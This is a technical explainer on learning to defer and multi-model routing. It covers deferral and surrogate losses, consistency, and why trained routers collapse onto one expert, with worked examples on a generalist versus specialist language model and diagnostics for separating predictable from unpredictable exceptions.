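# Expert imbalance in learning to defer: why routers collapse onto one expert, and the proposed remedies

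## Choosing among several experts: the decision and the loss that trains it

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which of several experts should handle each input. An expert is any person or fixed model that the system can ask, and examples include doctors, content moderators and prediction models of different sizes. The learned rule, called a router, scores every expert for each input and picks the one with the highest score. When one expert is the best choice for most inputs, the trained router may send it nearly everything, including inputs that a specialist would have handled better.

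Suppose a firm answers customers' questions with two language models. One is a large generalist that is right about most things but expensive to run. The other is a small specialist, trained on tax law, that is cheap to run but unreliable on anything else. The firm can put a number on each choice by adding the price of the call to the damage of a wrong answer. A wrong answer counts as 1, a call to the generalist as 0.30 and a call to the specialist as 0.05.

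| Which model is right | Cost of the generalist | Cost of the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Only the generalist | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Only the specialist | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 1.30 | 1.05 |

The price of 0.30 expresses a judgement: the firm would pay for about three calls to the generalist to avoid one wrong answer. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, write the cost of expert $k$ in the same way,

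$$c_k(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[g_k(x) \neq y] + \beta_k ,$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer and $g_k(x)$ the expert's answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The price $\beta_k$ falls due whether or not the expert is right.

Let $f(x,k)$ be the score that the router gives expert $k$, and let $r(x)$ be the expert with the highest score. With $p$ experts, the deferral loss is

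$$L_{\text{def}}(f,x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} c_k(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=k].$$

Exactly one indicator equals 1, so the sum is the cost of the expert that the router picked. The aim is to minimize the average of this loss over future inputs. The firm knows the costs in the table only for training examples, where it has both models' answers and the correct one. In use, the router receives only the question and has to pick before anyone knows which model will be right.

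### From rejecting an input to choosing who takes it

Deferral grew out of the older idea of a classifier that may decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting an input, that is, declining to classify it, and the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections. If every rejection incurs a fixed loss $c$, the classifier should answer only when the most probable class has probability at least $1-c$. Chow assumed that these probabilities were known.

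A fixed rejection cost does not account for how well the next decision-maker performs. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to address this. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at spotting non-pigmented cases, so a reject rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the system does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. They also proved that rejection is a special case of deferral. When the outside decision-maker has the same loss $\alpha$ on every example, shifting the penalty for passing by $\alpha$ makes the two training objectives identical.

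Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as an extra class alongside the ordinary labels and proposed a training loss with a theoretical guarantee. They also reported an early case of collapse onto the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained with their version of the loss from Madras and colleagues learned never to defer. The classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the comparison increasingly favoured the classifier.

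*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extended the loss to several experts. Its method starts with any standard classification loss, adds one extra class for each expert, and weights each expert's term by one minus that expert's cost.

### Training everything together, or only the router

Up to 2023, this work mostly concerned single-stage training, in which the system learns a classifier and the deferral rule together. The deferral loss then has an additional term for inputs the system keeps for its own classifier, equal to 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the system defers, the loss is the chosen expert's cost.

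Joint training helps because the classifier can concentrate on what the experts do badly. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with data in two groups, an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly, and a classifier limited to straight boundaries. Trained alone, the classifier fits neither group well, but when trained with the router it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, the joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that compares separately estimated confidences. The gain depended on a setting that stopped the classifier from fitting examples the expert already gets right. With the other settings they tried, joint training only matched the alternative.

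In two-stage training, the experts are trained before the router. Any classifier from the first stage becomes one of the experts, and only the scores $f(x,k)$ remain to be learned. Mao, Mohri and colleagues introduced this setting in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) with language models in mind, since retraining such a model alongside a router could take weeks or months. Cortes and colleagues add that the data behind an existing model may be private, so outsiders can use the model but cannot retrain it. Two-stage training gives up the chance to train a classifier to compensate for the experts' weaknesses, but a firm that rents ready-made models could not do that anyway.

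### Why training needs a substitute for the deferral loss

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The deferral loss can't train a network this way because its gradient is always either zero or undefined. Suppose the generalist's score for a question is 2.0 and the specialist's is 1.9. Raising the specialist's score to 1.95 changes neither the pick nor the loss, so the gradient is zero. Where the two scores cross, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined.

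Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the scores that should lead to the same decisions. The usual starting point is the softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{e^{f(x,k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{p} e^{f(x,j)}} .$$

If each training example came with a single correct expert $k$, the loss could be the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log s_k(x)$, which shrinks smoothly as that expert's score rises above the others. Deferral examples come with a cost for every expert instead. Mozannar and Sontag handle this by weighting the terms:

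$$\tilde{L}(f,x,y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{p} \Big(\max_{j} c_j(x,y) - c_k(x,y)\Big)\,\log s_k(x).$$

The factor in brackets is the reward of expert $k$, the weight with which the example pulls the router towards that expert. It is zero for the most costly expert and grows as an expert's cost falls. With two experts, the example pulls only towards the less costly one, with a weight equal to the difference between their costs. A tax question pulls towards the specialist with weight 1.25 if only the specialist answers it correctly, and towards the generalist with weight 0.75 if only the generalist does. If both are right, it still pulls towards the specialist, with weight 0.25, the difference in price. TDEF, the two-stage surrogate of Mao and colleagues that later work uses as its baseline, is also a cross-entropy with cost-dependent weights.

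### What consistency promises

A surrogate is useful only if making it small also makes the deferral loss small. At minimum, it should be consistent, which means that whenever the average surrogate loss of a sequence of routers approaches the lowest value any function could reach, their average deferral loss approaches its lowest value too.

The weighted cross-entropy above meets the requirement, and the reason is short. Fix an input $x$ and let $\bar{w}_k(x)$ be the average reward of expert $k$ over the answers that may turn out to be correct for it. The softmax values that minimise the surrogate are proportional to these averages:

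$$s_k^*(x) = \frac{\bar{w}_k(x)}{\sum_{j} \bar{w}_j(x)} .$$

The expert with the highest score therefore has the highest average reward. Each expert's reward is the same maximum minus that expert's cost, so the expert with the highest average reward also has the lowest expected cost.

This argument assumes that the router can output any softmax values at each input, independently of all other inputs, which no real router can do. Mao and colleagues point out that a family of linear functions or neural networks never contains every possible function, and that an asymptotic guarantee allows arbitrarily slow convergence. Mozannar and Sontag cite a stronger result from binary classification. When the model can only draw linear boundaries and even the best one makes some mistakes, minimising a convex surrogate can produce an arbitrarily high error.

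More recent theory replaces the promise about the limit with an inequality that holds for any router. For the logistic version of the loss in *Principled Approaches*, with $n_e$ experts and a surrogate loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, Mao and colleagues bound the excess deferral loss by

$$\sqrt{2}\,(n_e+1)\,\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

provided that the best model in the family is as good, in surrogate loss, as any function at all. The square root makes this a loose guarantee. With three experts and $\epsilon = 0.02$ the bound is 0.8, for costs that lie between 0 and 1. Suppose now that one specialist is the only source of a right answer on 5 percent of inputs. A system that never consults it adds about 0.05 to the average loss when errors are all that count. The inequality does not exclude such a system until $\epsilon$ falls below roughly 0.00008. Actual training may do far better than a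 worst-case bound, but a consistent loss and a neglected specialist are entirely compatible.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, also examine realizable consistency, a property that accounts for the limits of the model family. If some router in the family achieves a deferral loss of exactly zero, minimising the surrogate within that family should find a router that also does. The earlier consistent losses for several experts lack this property when costs depend on errors. The 2025 paper constructs losses that have it, though in the two-stage case only under additional assumptions. The property applies narrowly, because a deferral loss of zero requires a correct answer at no cost on every input, which is impossible when every available expert has a consultation cost.

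Consistency also does not prevent a model from underfitting its training data. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) traces this underfitting in joint training to the term that sums the contributions of all the experts. The problem is built into the loss when there are several experts, whereas with a single expert it arises only under extra assumptions.

### Expert imbalance and the meanings of coverage

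Cortes and colleagues use "expert imbalance" to mean that the same expert has the lowest cost on a large majority of inputs. This is a property of the experts, their prices and the inputs, so it can hold before any router is trained. How a router assigns inputs to experts is a separate matter. The literature blurs this difference by using "coverage" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three quantities.

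| Quantity | What it measures | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert coverage | Share of inputs on which an expert has the lowest cost | The inputs, the experts' abilities and their prices |
| Deferral share | Share of inputs that the router sends to an expert | The router's training |
| Classifier coverage | Share of inputs that a jointly trained classifier keeps for itself | The joint training of classifier and router |

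An experiment by Cortes and colleagues shows that expert coverage depends strongly on price. The experts were three Qwen 2.5 language models with 7 billion, 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, and the inputs were school-level mathematics and history questions. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2 percent of the questions. (Models that are both right tie in this setting, so the figure also depends on the tie-breaking rule.) With prices of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, and the same answers from the models, the smallest model became the best choice for 56.8 percent and the largest for 31.2 percent. These shares come from comparing costs after the models have answered, and even the best attainable router, which sees only the question, may be unable to reproduce them.

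Mozannar and Sontag use "coverage" to mean classifier coverage, the fraction of examples that the system does not defer. In one of their image experiments, the joint method kept 51.7 percent of the inputs for the classifier and reached 96.3 percent overall accuracy, while a method that compares confidences kept 79.5 percent and reached 95.1 percent. Low coverage means that the system defers many examples, but it does not measure whether one expert among several receives all of them.

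### Why balanced labels do not mean balanced experts

Expert imbalance resembles label imbalance in classification, where one label is far more common than the others and the classifier neglects the rare ones, but either can occur without the other. A service might sort scanned letters into four equally common categories, using a cheap text reader for every printed letter and an expensive specialist for the one in twenty that is handwritten. Even if handwriting is equally common in all four categories, the text reader has 95 percent of the expert coverage. Conversely, nearly all bank transactions may be labeled "legitimate" while two experts, each reliable for a different half of the customers, have equal coverage.

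Cortes and colleagues make the same point with a one-dimensional example of four classes and three experts, in which each expert's accuracy depends on the region of the input and not necessarily on the class. This also occurs in their language-model experiment, where the letter of the correct multiple-choice answer does not determine which model can find it. Counting labels would have missed the imbalance even where they deliberately tied ability to class. In one CIFAR-10 set-up, a synthetic expert was always right on seven of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest, so it was the natural choice for about 70 percent of the images even though the ten classes are equally common.

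The training data also differ from those of ordinary classification, where each example has one correct label and every mistake usually counts the same. In deferral, several experts can be right about the same input, and a poor choice may be trivial or serious. Sending the firm's generalist a question that both models can answer adds 0.25 to the deferral loss compared with the best choice, while sending it one that only the tax specialist can answer adds 1.25. Counting how often each expert has the lowest cost treats these two examples alike, although the second adds five times as much loss.

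## When sending almost everything to one expert is correct

The router's choice for one input does not change the cost of any other. The best possible router therefore takes each input on its own and picks the expert with the lowest expected cost, given what it can see:

$$r^*(x) = \arg\min_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\big[c_k(x,y)\mid x\big].$$

*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum et al., 2022) states this rule for a classifier and one expert with a fixed deferral penalty. For several experts without penalties, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that the best policy is to follow whoever is most likely to be right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier et al., 2026) adds that these probabilities need not sum to 1 across experts, since several experts can be right about the same input. The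 best policy may therefore send no inputs to a good expert. If, on every kind of input, one expert is right 90 percent of the time and another with the same penalty is right 85 percent of the time, the best router never uses the second.

### What a higher price has to buy

Let $\alpha_k(x)$ be the probability that expert $k$ answers input $x$ correctly. When cost is error plus price, the expected cost is $1-\alpha_k(x)+\beta_k$. In a comparison of a dearer expert $a$ with a cheaper expert $b$ the ones cancel, and the dearer expert is the better choice only if

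$$\alpha_a(x)-\alpha_b(x) > \beta_a-\beta_b .$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this condition in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* for cascades, in which a cheap model runs first and a rule decides whether to call a more expensive one. For the firm with the two language models, the price difference is 0.25. Suppose the generalist has a 95 percent chance of answering a tax question correctly and the specialist has an 80 percent chance. The gain of 0.15 is less than the price difference, so the question should go to the specialist even though the generalist is more accurate. On an employment law question, where the chances are 90 and 40 percent, the gain of 0.50 justifies using the generalist.

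The condition depends on the difference between the experts, so the cheaper model's low confidence is not enough to justify using the more expensive one. Jitkrittum and colleagues give the example of mislabeled data, where both models perform at chance and a rule based on the cheaper model's confidence calls the more expensive model without any benefit. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by splitting a model's expected loss into a part that a better predictor could remove and a part that no predictor could. When the irreducible part is large, routing to a stronger model is ineffective.

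Sending every input to an expensive generalist is optimal if its gain in accuracy over a cheap small model outweighs the difference in price on every input. If the gain never outweighs the difference, the small model should get every input. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) uses the same rule with an adjustable weight on price. At a weight of zero the router ignores price, and a high weight pushes it towards the cheap models.

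Some departures from the rule also matter more than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that each wrong choice adds the difference in expected cost between the two options. Sending the tax question to the generalist would add 0.10, and sending the employment question to the specialist would add 0.25. When two experts have nearly the same expected cost, a router can send all the work to one of them with almost no increase in expected cost.

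### Why the oracle's shares are not a target

An outcome-aware oracle picks the cheapest expert after seeing which answers are right. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate what such an oracle could achieve from what the best router could achieve with a given input, and both from what the best single model achieves. In terms of cost, the three are in a fixed order:

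$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k c_k(x,y)\big]}_{\text{outcome-aware oracle}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_k \mathbb{E}[c_k(x,y)\mid x]\big]}_{\text{best attainable router}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_k \mathbb{E}\big[c_k(x,y)\big]}_{\text{best constant choice}} .$$

The oracle picks the expert with the lowest cost for each outcome, while a router must choose before the outcome is known and can only minimize expected cost given the input. The best possible router has the same expected cost as the best single expert exactly when one expert has the lowest expected cost on essentially every input.

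With the pair of experts whose accuracies are 90 and 85 percent, an oracle can use the weaker expert even though the best router never does. If their mistakes are independent, the weaker expert is right and the stronger one wrong on 8.5 percent of inputs. The oracle sends those inputs to the weaker expert, but a router could not have identified them from the inputs themselves.

A router that matches the oracle's split between experts can make more errors than one that ignores it. Suppose only the generalist is right on 90 percent of inputs, only the specialist is right on the other 10 percent, and the router can't tell from an input which expert is right. A router that reproduces the oracle's 90–10 split then has to choose at random, and its error rate is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. Always using the generalist gives an error rate of 0.10.

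Differences in cost widen the gap between how often a model is the best choice in hindsight and how often a router should choose it in advance. In the Qwen experiment of Cortes and colleagues, the largest model cost 0.9 more than the smallest and was still the best choice in hindsight for almost a third of the questions. But a router should prefer it to the smallest model only when, given only the question, its probability of being right is more than 0.9 higher, which requires near certainty that the largest model will succeed and the smallest will fail.

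Some of an oracle's advantage may also be luck, because language models often sample their answers at random. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one vision-language model with different random seeds and drew 16 answers from each copy to 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered by a copy if at least a tenth of that copy's answers were right. An oracle that chose the best copy for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single copy. When they shuffled the answers to each problem among the copies, which removes any specialisation, the oracle's advantage still averaged 9.6 points.

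Luck accounts for less of the gap between the oracle and the best router when the models differ more. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a pool of nine models and replaced each model's single answers with the majority result of ten, and about 93 percent of the gap remained.

### A specialist behind an imperfect flag

Most real inputs give some hint about which expert is right. Suppose again that only the generalist is right on 90 percent of inputs, only the specialist is right on the other 10 percent, and their prices are equal. Suppose also that a visible feature, such as a keyword, appears in 80 percent of the specialist's inputs and, as a false alarm, in 10 percent of the generalist's.

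Of 100 inputs, the flag marks 17, of which 8 need the specialist and 9 need the generalist, so the generalist is the better choice even on flagged inputs. Only 2 of the 83 unflagged inputs need the specialist. The best attainable router therefore always uses the generalist and has a loss of 0.10. Sending the flagged inputs to the specialist would raise the loss to 0.11, even though the flag marks 8 of the 10 inputs that need the specialist.

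| | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs flagged | 17% | 12.5% |
| Specialist right on flagged inputs | 47% | 64% |
| Loss if flagged inputs go to the specialist | 0.11 | 0.065 |
| Loss if everything goes to the generalist | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best share for the specialist | 0% | 12.5% |

With 5 percent false alarms, the flagged inputs include 8 cases that need the specialist and only 4.5 that do not. The best router now sends all of them to the specialist, which is 12.5 percent of all inputs, and its loss falls to 0.065. It uses the specialist more often than the oracle because it accepts some false alarms to catch most of the real cases. When the false-alarm rate is above about 8.9 percent, false alarms outnumber the real cases among flagged inputs, and the best router sends nothing to the specialist. A small change in the quality of one feature can therefore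 move the correct deferral share from zero to 12.5 percent, even though the experts and their coverage stay the same.

The switching point also depends on the experts' relative costs. At 5 percent false alarms, the specialist's accuracy on flagged inputs is 0.28 higher than the generalist's, so if it costs over 0.28 more, it should again receive nothing. At 10 percent false alarms, the specialist is about 0.06 less accurate on those inputs, so it should receive them if it is cheaper by more than that.

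### Three situations behind the same deferral shares

When a table of deferral shares shows the generalist receiving everything, there are at least three possible explanations. The generalist may be the best choice for every input, for instance because the specialist is right only where the generalist is also right. The specialist may be the better choice for some inputs, but the router has no way to predict which ones, as with the flag that has 10 percent false alarms. Or those inputs may be predictable, as with the better flag, and the router has failed to learn them, which is the only one of the three cases that is a training failure.

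| Situation | Oracle's loss | Best attainable loss | Loss of the collapsed router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist best everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unpredictable exceptions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Predictable exceptions, missed | 0 | 0.065 | 0.10 |

The collapsed router has the same shares and the same loss in every row. The oracle's loss shows whether exceptions exist, but determining whether training went wrong requires the best attainable loss, which is usually unknown.

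### Telling them apart

The first diagnostic step is to compare the router's loss on new data with that of the best constant choice, which sends every input to the same expert. A router with a higher loss has failed regardless of what the inputs reveal, because it could have made that constant choice. Equal losses are compatible with all three situations. Shihab and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals become invalid if the evaluator selects the best single model on the same examples used for the comparison.

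The next measurement is the router's accuracy on the specialist's region, the inputs where the specialist has the lowest cost. If this region is nearly empty across repeated runs, the generalist is the best choice for almost every input. If the region is sizeable and the router is mostly wrong there, the router is missing inputs that should go to the specialist, whether or not they are predictable. High accuracy in the region doesn't prove that the router works well. With the weaker flag, sending flagged inputs to the specialist raises accuracy in its region from 0 to 80 percent but makes the system worse overall.

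Cakiroglu and colleagues derive a break-even condition that accounts for both kinds of mistake. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which the choice of expert matters and $L$ the oracle's advantage over the best constant choice. A router with error rate $e$ on those inputs gains $L-De$ over the constant choice, so it helps only if $e<L/D$. In the generalist–specialist example, every input matters and $L$ is 0.10, so the router must misdirect fewer than 10 percent of inputs. The better flag meets this condition, misdirecting 6.5 percent, but the weaker one misdirects 11 percent and does worse than the constant choice.

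Telling predictable exceptions from unpredictable ones requires trying a more capable router or better features. A lookup table is a simple first attempt. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 language models twice on 294 questions and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times. The best single model failed on 29 questions that another model got right. Assigning one fixed model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29. This figure is optimistic because Lee chose and scored the assignments on the same questions. Also, 5.37 percent of all scores changed between two identical runs. If such a table beats always choosing the same expert on new data, and a trained router with the same information does not, the problem is the router's training.

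For any feature with a few possible values, Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the best attainable accuracy. For each value, they calculate the share of all inputs that have that value and that each expert answers correctly. They then take the largest share for each value and add these together. For the better flag this gives $0.08+0.855=0.935$, which is one minus the loss of 0.065. They also give confidence limits for the sum. If the upper limit is low, this feature cannot help much, but the full text of the question may still contain something useful.

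Another way to check whether inputs predict which expert will do well is to compare routers trained on real and shuffled labels. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a benchmark for routing video-generation prompts, reports that a router trained on real labels beat the best fixed options by 0.188, while one trained on shuffled labels beat them by 0.010, so the prompts do predict which option will do well. The same analysis of twelve closed models from another benchmark found almost no predictable specialisation.

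Shuffling can also reveal that a router ignores its input. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers on data in which 79.3 percent of the labels named the smallest of four models, and the routers always predicted that model. Using controls with random features and shuffled labels, they traced the collapse to the label proportions. The routers did ignore their input, but a router with nothing useful to learn from would behave the same way.

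Cakiroglu and colleagues produced both kinds of exception in controlled tests. When they tied the specialist to a visible feature of the problem, a router recovered 0.079 of the 0.146 oracle gap. They also pooled five larger and five smaller models. A statistical test detected real differences in which problems each could solve, but none of their routers gained anything.

Lu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at a more capable router. They increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,371 questions, used a larger text encoder and fine-tuned eight routers end to end. Accuracy rose by 1.24 percentage points on average but stayed 13.27 points below the oracle. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain most of that gap, though a different architecture might still extract more from the same questions. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more than the question, such as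 the beginning of a model's answer. That could make some exceptions predictable, but the system would have to generate part of an answer before choosing a model.

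## How uneven coverage and prices shape a trained router

Any explanation of why a router misses exceptions it could have predicted has to start with the loss that training minimises, which is usually TDEF for routers over fixed experts. Cortes and colleagues found that TDEF routers over the three Qwen models collapsed onto the largest model when only errors counted, and onto the smallest once the models had prices.

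### The exact form of the two-stage loss

In their two-stage paper, Mao and colleagues start with a trained classifier $g_0$ and $n_e$ further experts. The router either keeps an input with the classifier, which is option 0, or passes it to an expert. The loss on one training example is

$$L_{\text{TDEF}}(f,x,y)=\mathbb{1}[g_0(x)=y]\;\ell(f,x,0)+\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\big(1-c_j(x,y)\big)\,\ell(f,x,j),$$

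where $\ell(f,x,k)$ is any standard classification loss that treats option $k$ as the right class. With cross-entropy it is $-\log s_k(x)$. The classifier has no price here, so its cost is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the indicator in the first term is one minus that cost. Every option therefore has the same kind of weight:

$$L_{\text{TDEF}}(f,x,y)=-\sum_{k=0}^{n_e}\big(1-c_k(x,y)\big)\log s_k(x).$$

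The joint-training loss of Mao and colleagues has the same expert terms, but its first term pulls the model towards the correct label on every example. Two-stage training can't change the classifier, so an example pulls the router towards option 0 only if the classifier already gets it right.

Mao and colleagues fix the score of option 0 at the highest score that the classifier gives any label, and train only the experts' scores. The router can still produce any softmax values, because the experts' scores can rise or fall relative to the fixed one, but the fixed score affects where training starts. If the classifier's top score is 10 and an untrained router scores every expert near 0, the router begins by keeping every input. A second version of the loss fixes the score at 0, which removes this initial advantage. Cortes and colleagues instead count any such classifier among the $p$ experts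 and learn a score for each.

### Turning costs into rewards

The deferral loss charges for the expert that the router picked, whereas a classification loss penalises the router for failing to pick the right one. A short calculation connects them. Let $m$ be any number that does not depend on the router's choice. The router leaves $p-1$ experts unpicked, so adding up $m-c_k$ over those experts gives $(p-1)m$, minus all the costs, plus the cost of the expert it did pick. Rearranged, this is

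$$L_{\text{def}}(f,x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}(m-c_k)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)\neq k]\;+\;\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{p}c_k-(p-1)m\Big].$$

Training cannot change the bracketed term, so we can drop it. The remaining terms give a penalty of $m-c_k$ for not choosing expert $k$, and this amount is the expert's reward. Replacing each indicator with $-\log s_k(x)$ turns the sum into a weighted cross-entropy.

Cortes and colleagues prove two versions of this identity. With $m=1$, the reward is one minus the expert's own cost, as in TDEF. With $m$ equal to the sum of all the costs, the reward is the sum of the other experts' costs. MILD uses the second version, so it differs from the published TDEF in its reward formula as well as its added margin parameters, and a comparison between the two reflects both differences. Mozannar and Sontag's weights correspond to a third choice, with $m$ equal to the highest cost on the example.

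All these versions give the same deferral loss up to a constant, and in each of them the rewards of two experts differ by the difference in their costs. But the versions behave differently in training because a larger $m$ adds the same amount to every expert's reward, and this shared amount pulls the softmax towards equal probabilities.

The first version also needs costs between 0 and 1. With a price of 1.0, the largest Qwen model would have a reward of 0 when right and $-1$ when wrong. With a negative weight, the cross-entropy loss falls without limit as that model's softmax value approaches zero. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by dividing every cost by a common bound of at least one plus the highest price before subtracting it from 1.

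### What softmax training fits

For a cross-entropy with weights $w_k$ that add up to $W$, Montreuil and colleagues give the gradient with respect to each score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x,k)}=W s_k(x)-w_k .$$

Training raises an expert's score when its softmax value is below its share of the total weight and lowers it when the value is above that share. On average, each softmax value therefore settles at the expert's share of the average reward, $s_k^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[w_k\mid x]/\mathbb{E}[W\mid x]$, which is the same kind of target as that of Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

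Cortes and colleagues treat these normalised rewards as the probability that expert $k$ is the "label" of input $x$, which lets them apply the theory of imbalanced classification to experts.

Substituting the rewards shows how far apart two experts end up:

$$s_a^*(x)-s_b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c_b\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[c_a\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[W\mid x]} .$$

The sign of the gap depends only on which expert has the lower expected cost, so every version leads to the same decision in the ideal case. The size of the gap also depends on the total reward. When that total is large, the gap may be so small that a slight fitting error reverses the decision and selects the wrong expert.

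### The pull towards the most accurate expert

In the earlier example of the generalist and the specialist, with equal prices and 90/10 coverage, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 for every input if there are no useful features. Softmax training fits exactly those probabilities. The router then correctly picks the expert with the higher score every time, so the generalist's deferral share is 100 percent.

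With the flag added at 5 percent false alarms, 87.5 of every 100 inputs have no flag. The specialist is right on 2 of these and the generalist on 85.5. The specialist's score minus the generalist's equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their fitted probabilities, which is $\ln(2/85.5)\approx-3.76$ on these inputs. On flagged inputs, the specialist is right on 8 and the generalist on 4.5, so the log-odds are $\ln(8/4.5)\approx+0.58$. The flag must therefore raise the specialist's relative score by 4.33, and the first 3.76 of that rise changes no decision because the generalist's score is still higher.

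A router's training loss can be close to its minimum while the router still sends every input to the generalist. Suppose a router has fitted the unflagged inputs perfectly, and its log-odds on flagged inputs have risen to just below zero. Its average cross-entropy is 0.182, compared with 0.325 for a router that ignores the flag and a minimum of 0.177. It has made 97 percent of the possible improvement in cross-entropy, but its deferral loss is still 0.10 instead of 0.065 because every input still goes to the generalist.

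Several ordinary features of training can leave a router in that position. One is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting. If the specialist's relative score is $b+w$ on flagged inputs and $b$ on the rest, adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the average loss shrinks $w$ from 4.33 as $\lambda$ grows, and $b$ rises a little to compensate. Once $w$ falls below 3.11, at $\lambda\approx0.0056$, the router stops choosing the specialist even on flagged inputs. If the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ against the summed loss, a common default, that threshold corresponds to about 180 training examples. With fewer examples, the best penalised fit is a collapsed router, even when the data are perfectly representative.

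Stopping early has a similar effect. When training starts from equal scores, the gradient lowers $b$ about 23 times as fast as it raises $w$, because most examples favour the generalist and only a few carry the flag. The router therefore learns that the specialist is rarely right long before it learns that flagged inputs are the exception. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, the router takes roughly 800 steps to start sending flagged inputs to the specialist. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter, change these figures considerably.

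A small training set can also hide the specialist's advantage on the flagged inputs. In about one in five random training sets of 100 examples, the specialist is the better choice for at most half of the flagged inputs, so even a lookup table fitted without error would collapse. With 1,000 examples, this happens in about one set in a thousand. The ratio between the experts is 90 to 10 in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of specialist examples. In the Qwen experiment, Cortes and colleagues trained the router on 4,000 questions. If those resembled the test questions, the smallest model was the best choice for only about 200 of them when errors alone counted.

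Finally, the router may compute a poor version of a good feature. The text of a question may contain the better flag, while a small encoder, the network that turns text into numbers, extracts one with more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is above 8.9 percent, even a router that fits the weaker flag perfectly sends every question to the generalist, and the exceptions look unpredictable until someone tries a better encoder.

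### When both experts are often right

In the example so far, exactly one expert is right on each input. Real experts overlap, and TDEF's reward favors every expert that is right, even when another is right too. Suppose the specialist is right on 95 percent of its own inputs and 20 percent of all others, while the generalist is right on 80 percent of the specialist's inputs and 90 percent of the others. Prices are again equal.

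| Inputs | Specialist's target, one minus own cost | Specialist's target, sum of others' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's own | 54% | 80% |
| All others | 18% | 11% |

With the first reward, a 15-point advantage in accuracy becomes a target of 54 percent, just above the 50 percent threshold. The log-odds have to rise from $-1.50$ to $+0.17$, and a router that makes less than nine-tenths of that rise does not choose the specialist. The second reward separates the experts better because it depends on their error rates, here 5 and 20 percent, which differ by a factor of four. The accuracies are much closer in relative terms.

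An experiment by Montreuil and colleagues fits this account, though it does not isolate the cause. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and added eight specialists with overlapping domains, each right 90 percent of the time within its domain and 10 percent outside it. They froze the classifier and trained two routers on top of it. A softmax router with a two-stage loss closely related to TDEF reached 90.4 percent accuracy, slightly below the 91.3 percent of the classifier alone. A router that estimated each expert's chance of being right separately, without requiring the estimates to add up to 1, reached 95.5 percent. Both routers used the same optimiser settings, so tuning the softmax router separately might have narrowed the gap.

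### The pull towards the cheapest expert

Prices can reduce the use of good experts, as intended. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, a small image classifier with 70.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 could defer to three larger networks. The TDEF system reached 77.7 percent accuracy when the experts were free, but only 72.4 percent when they were priced at 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. At those prices, deferring was worthwhile only if an expert was at least 30 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier, so most of the lost accuracy may come from the system responding correctly to the prices.

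The Qwen prices of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 are far more uneven. Under the second version of the reward, where an expert's reward is the sum of the other experts' costs, the targets for a question depend on which models answer it correctly.

| Models that are right | Target, largest | Target, middle | Target, smallest | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20.6% | 32.4% | 47.1% | 3.4 |
| Only the largest | 36.5% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 7.4 |
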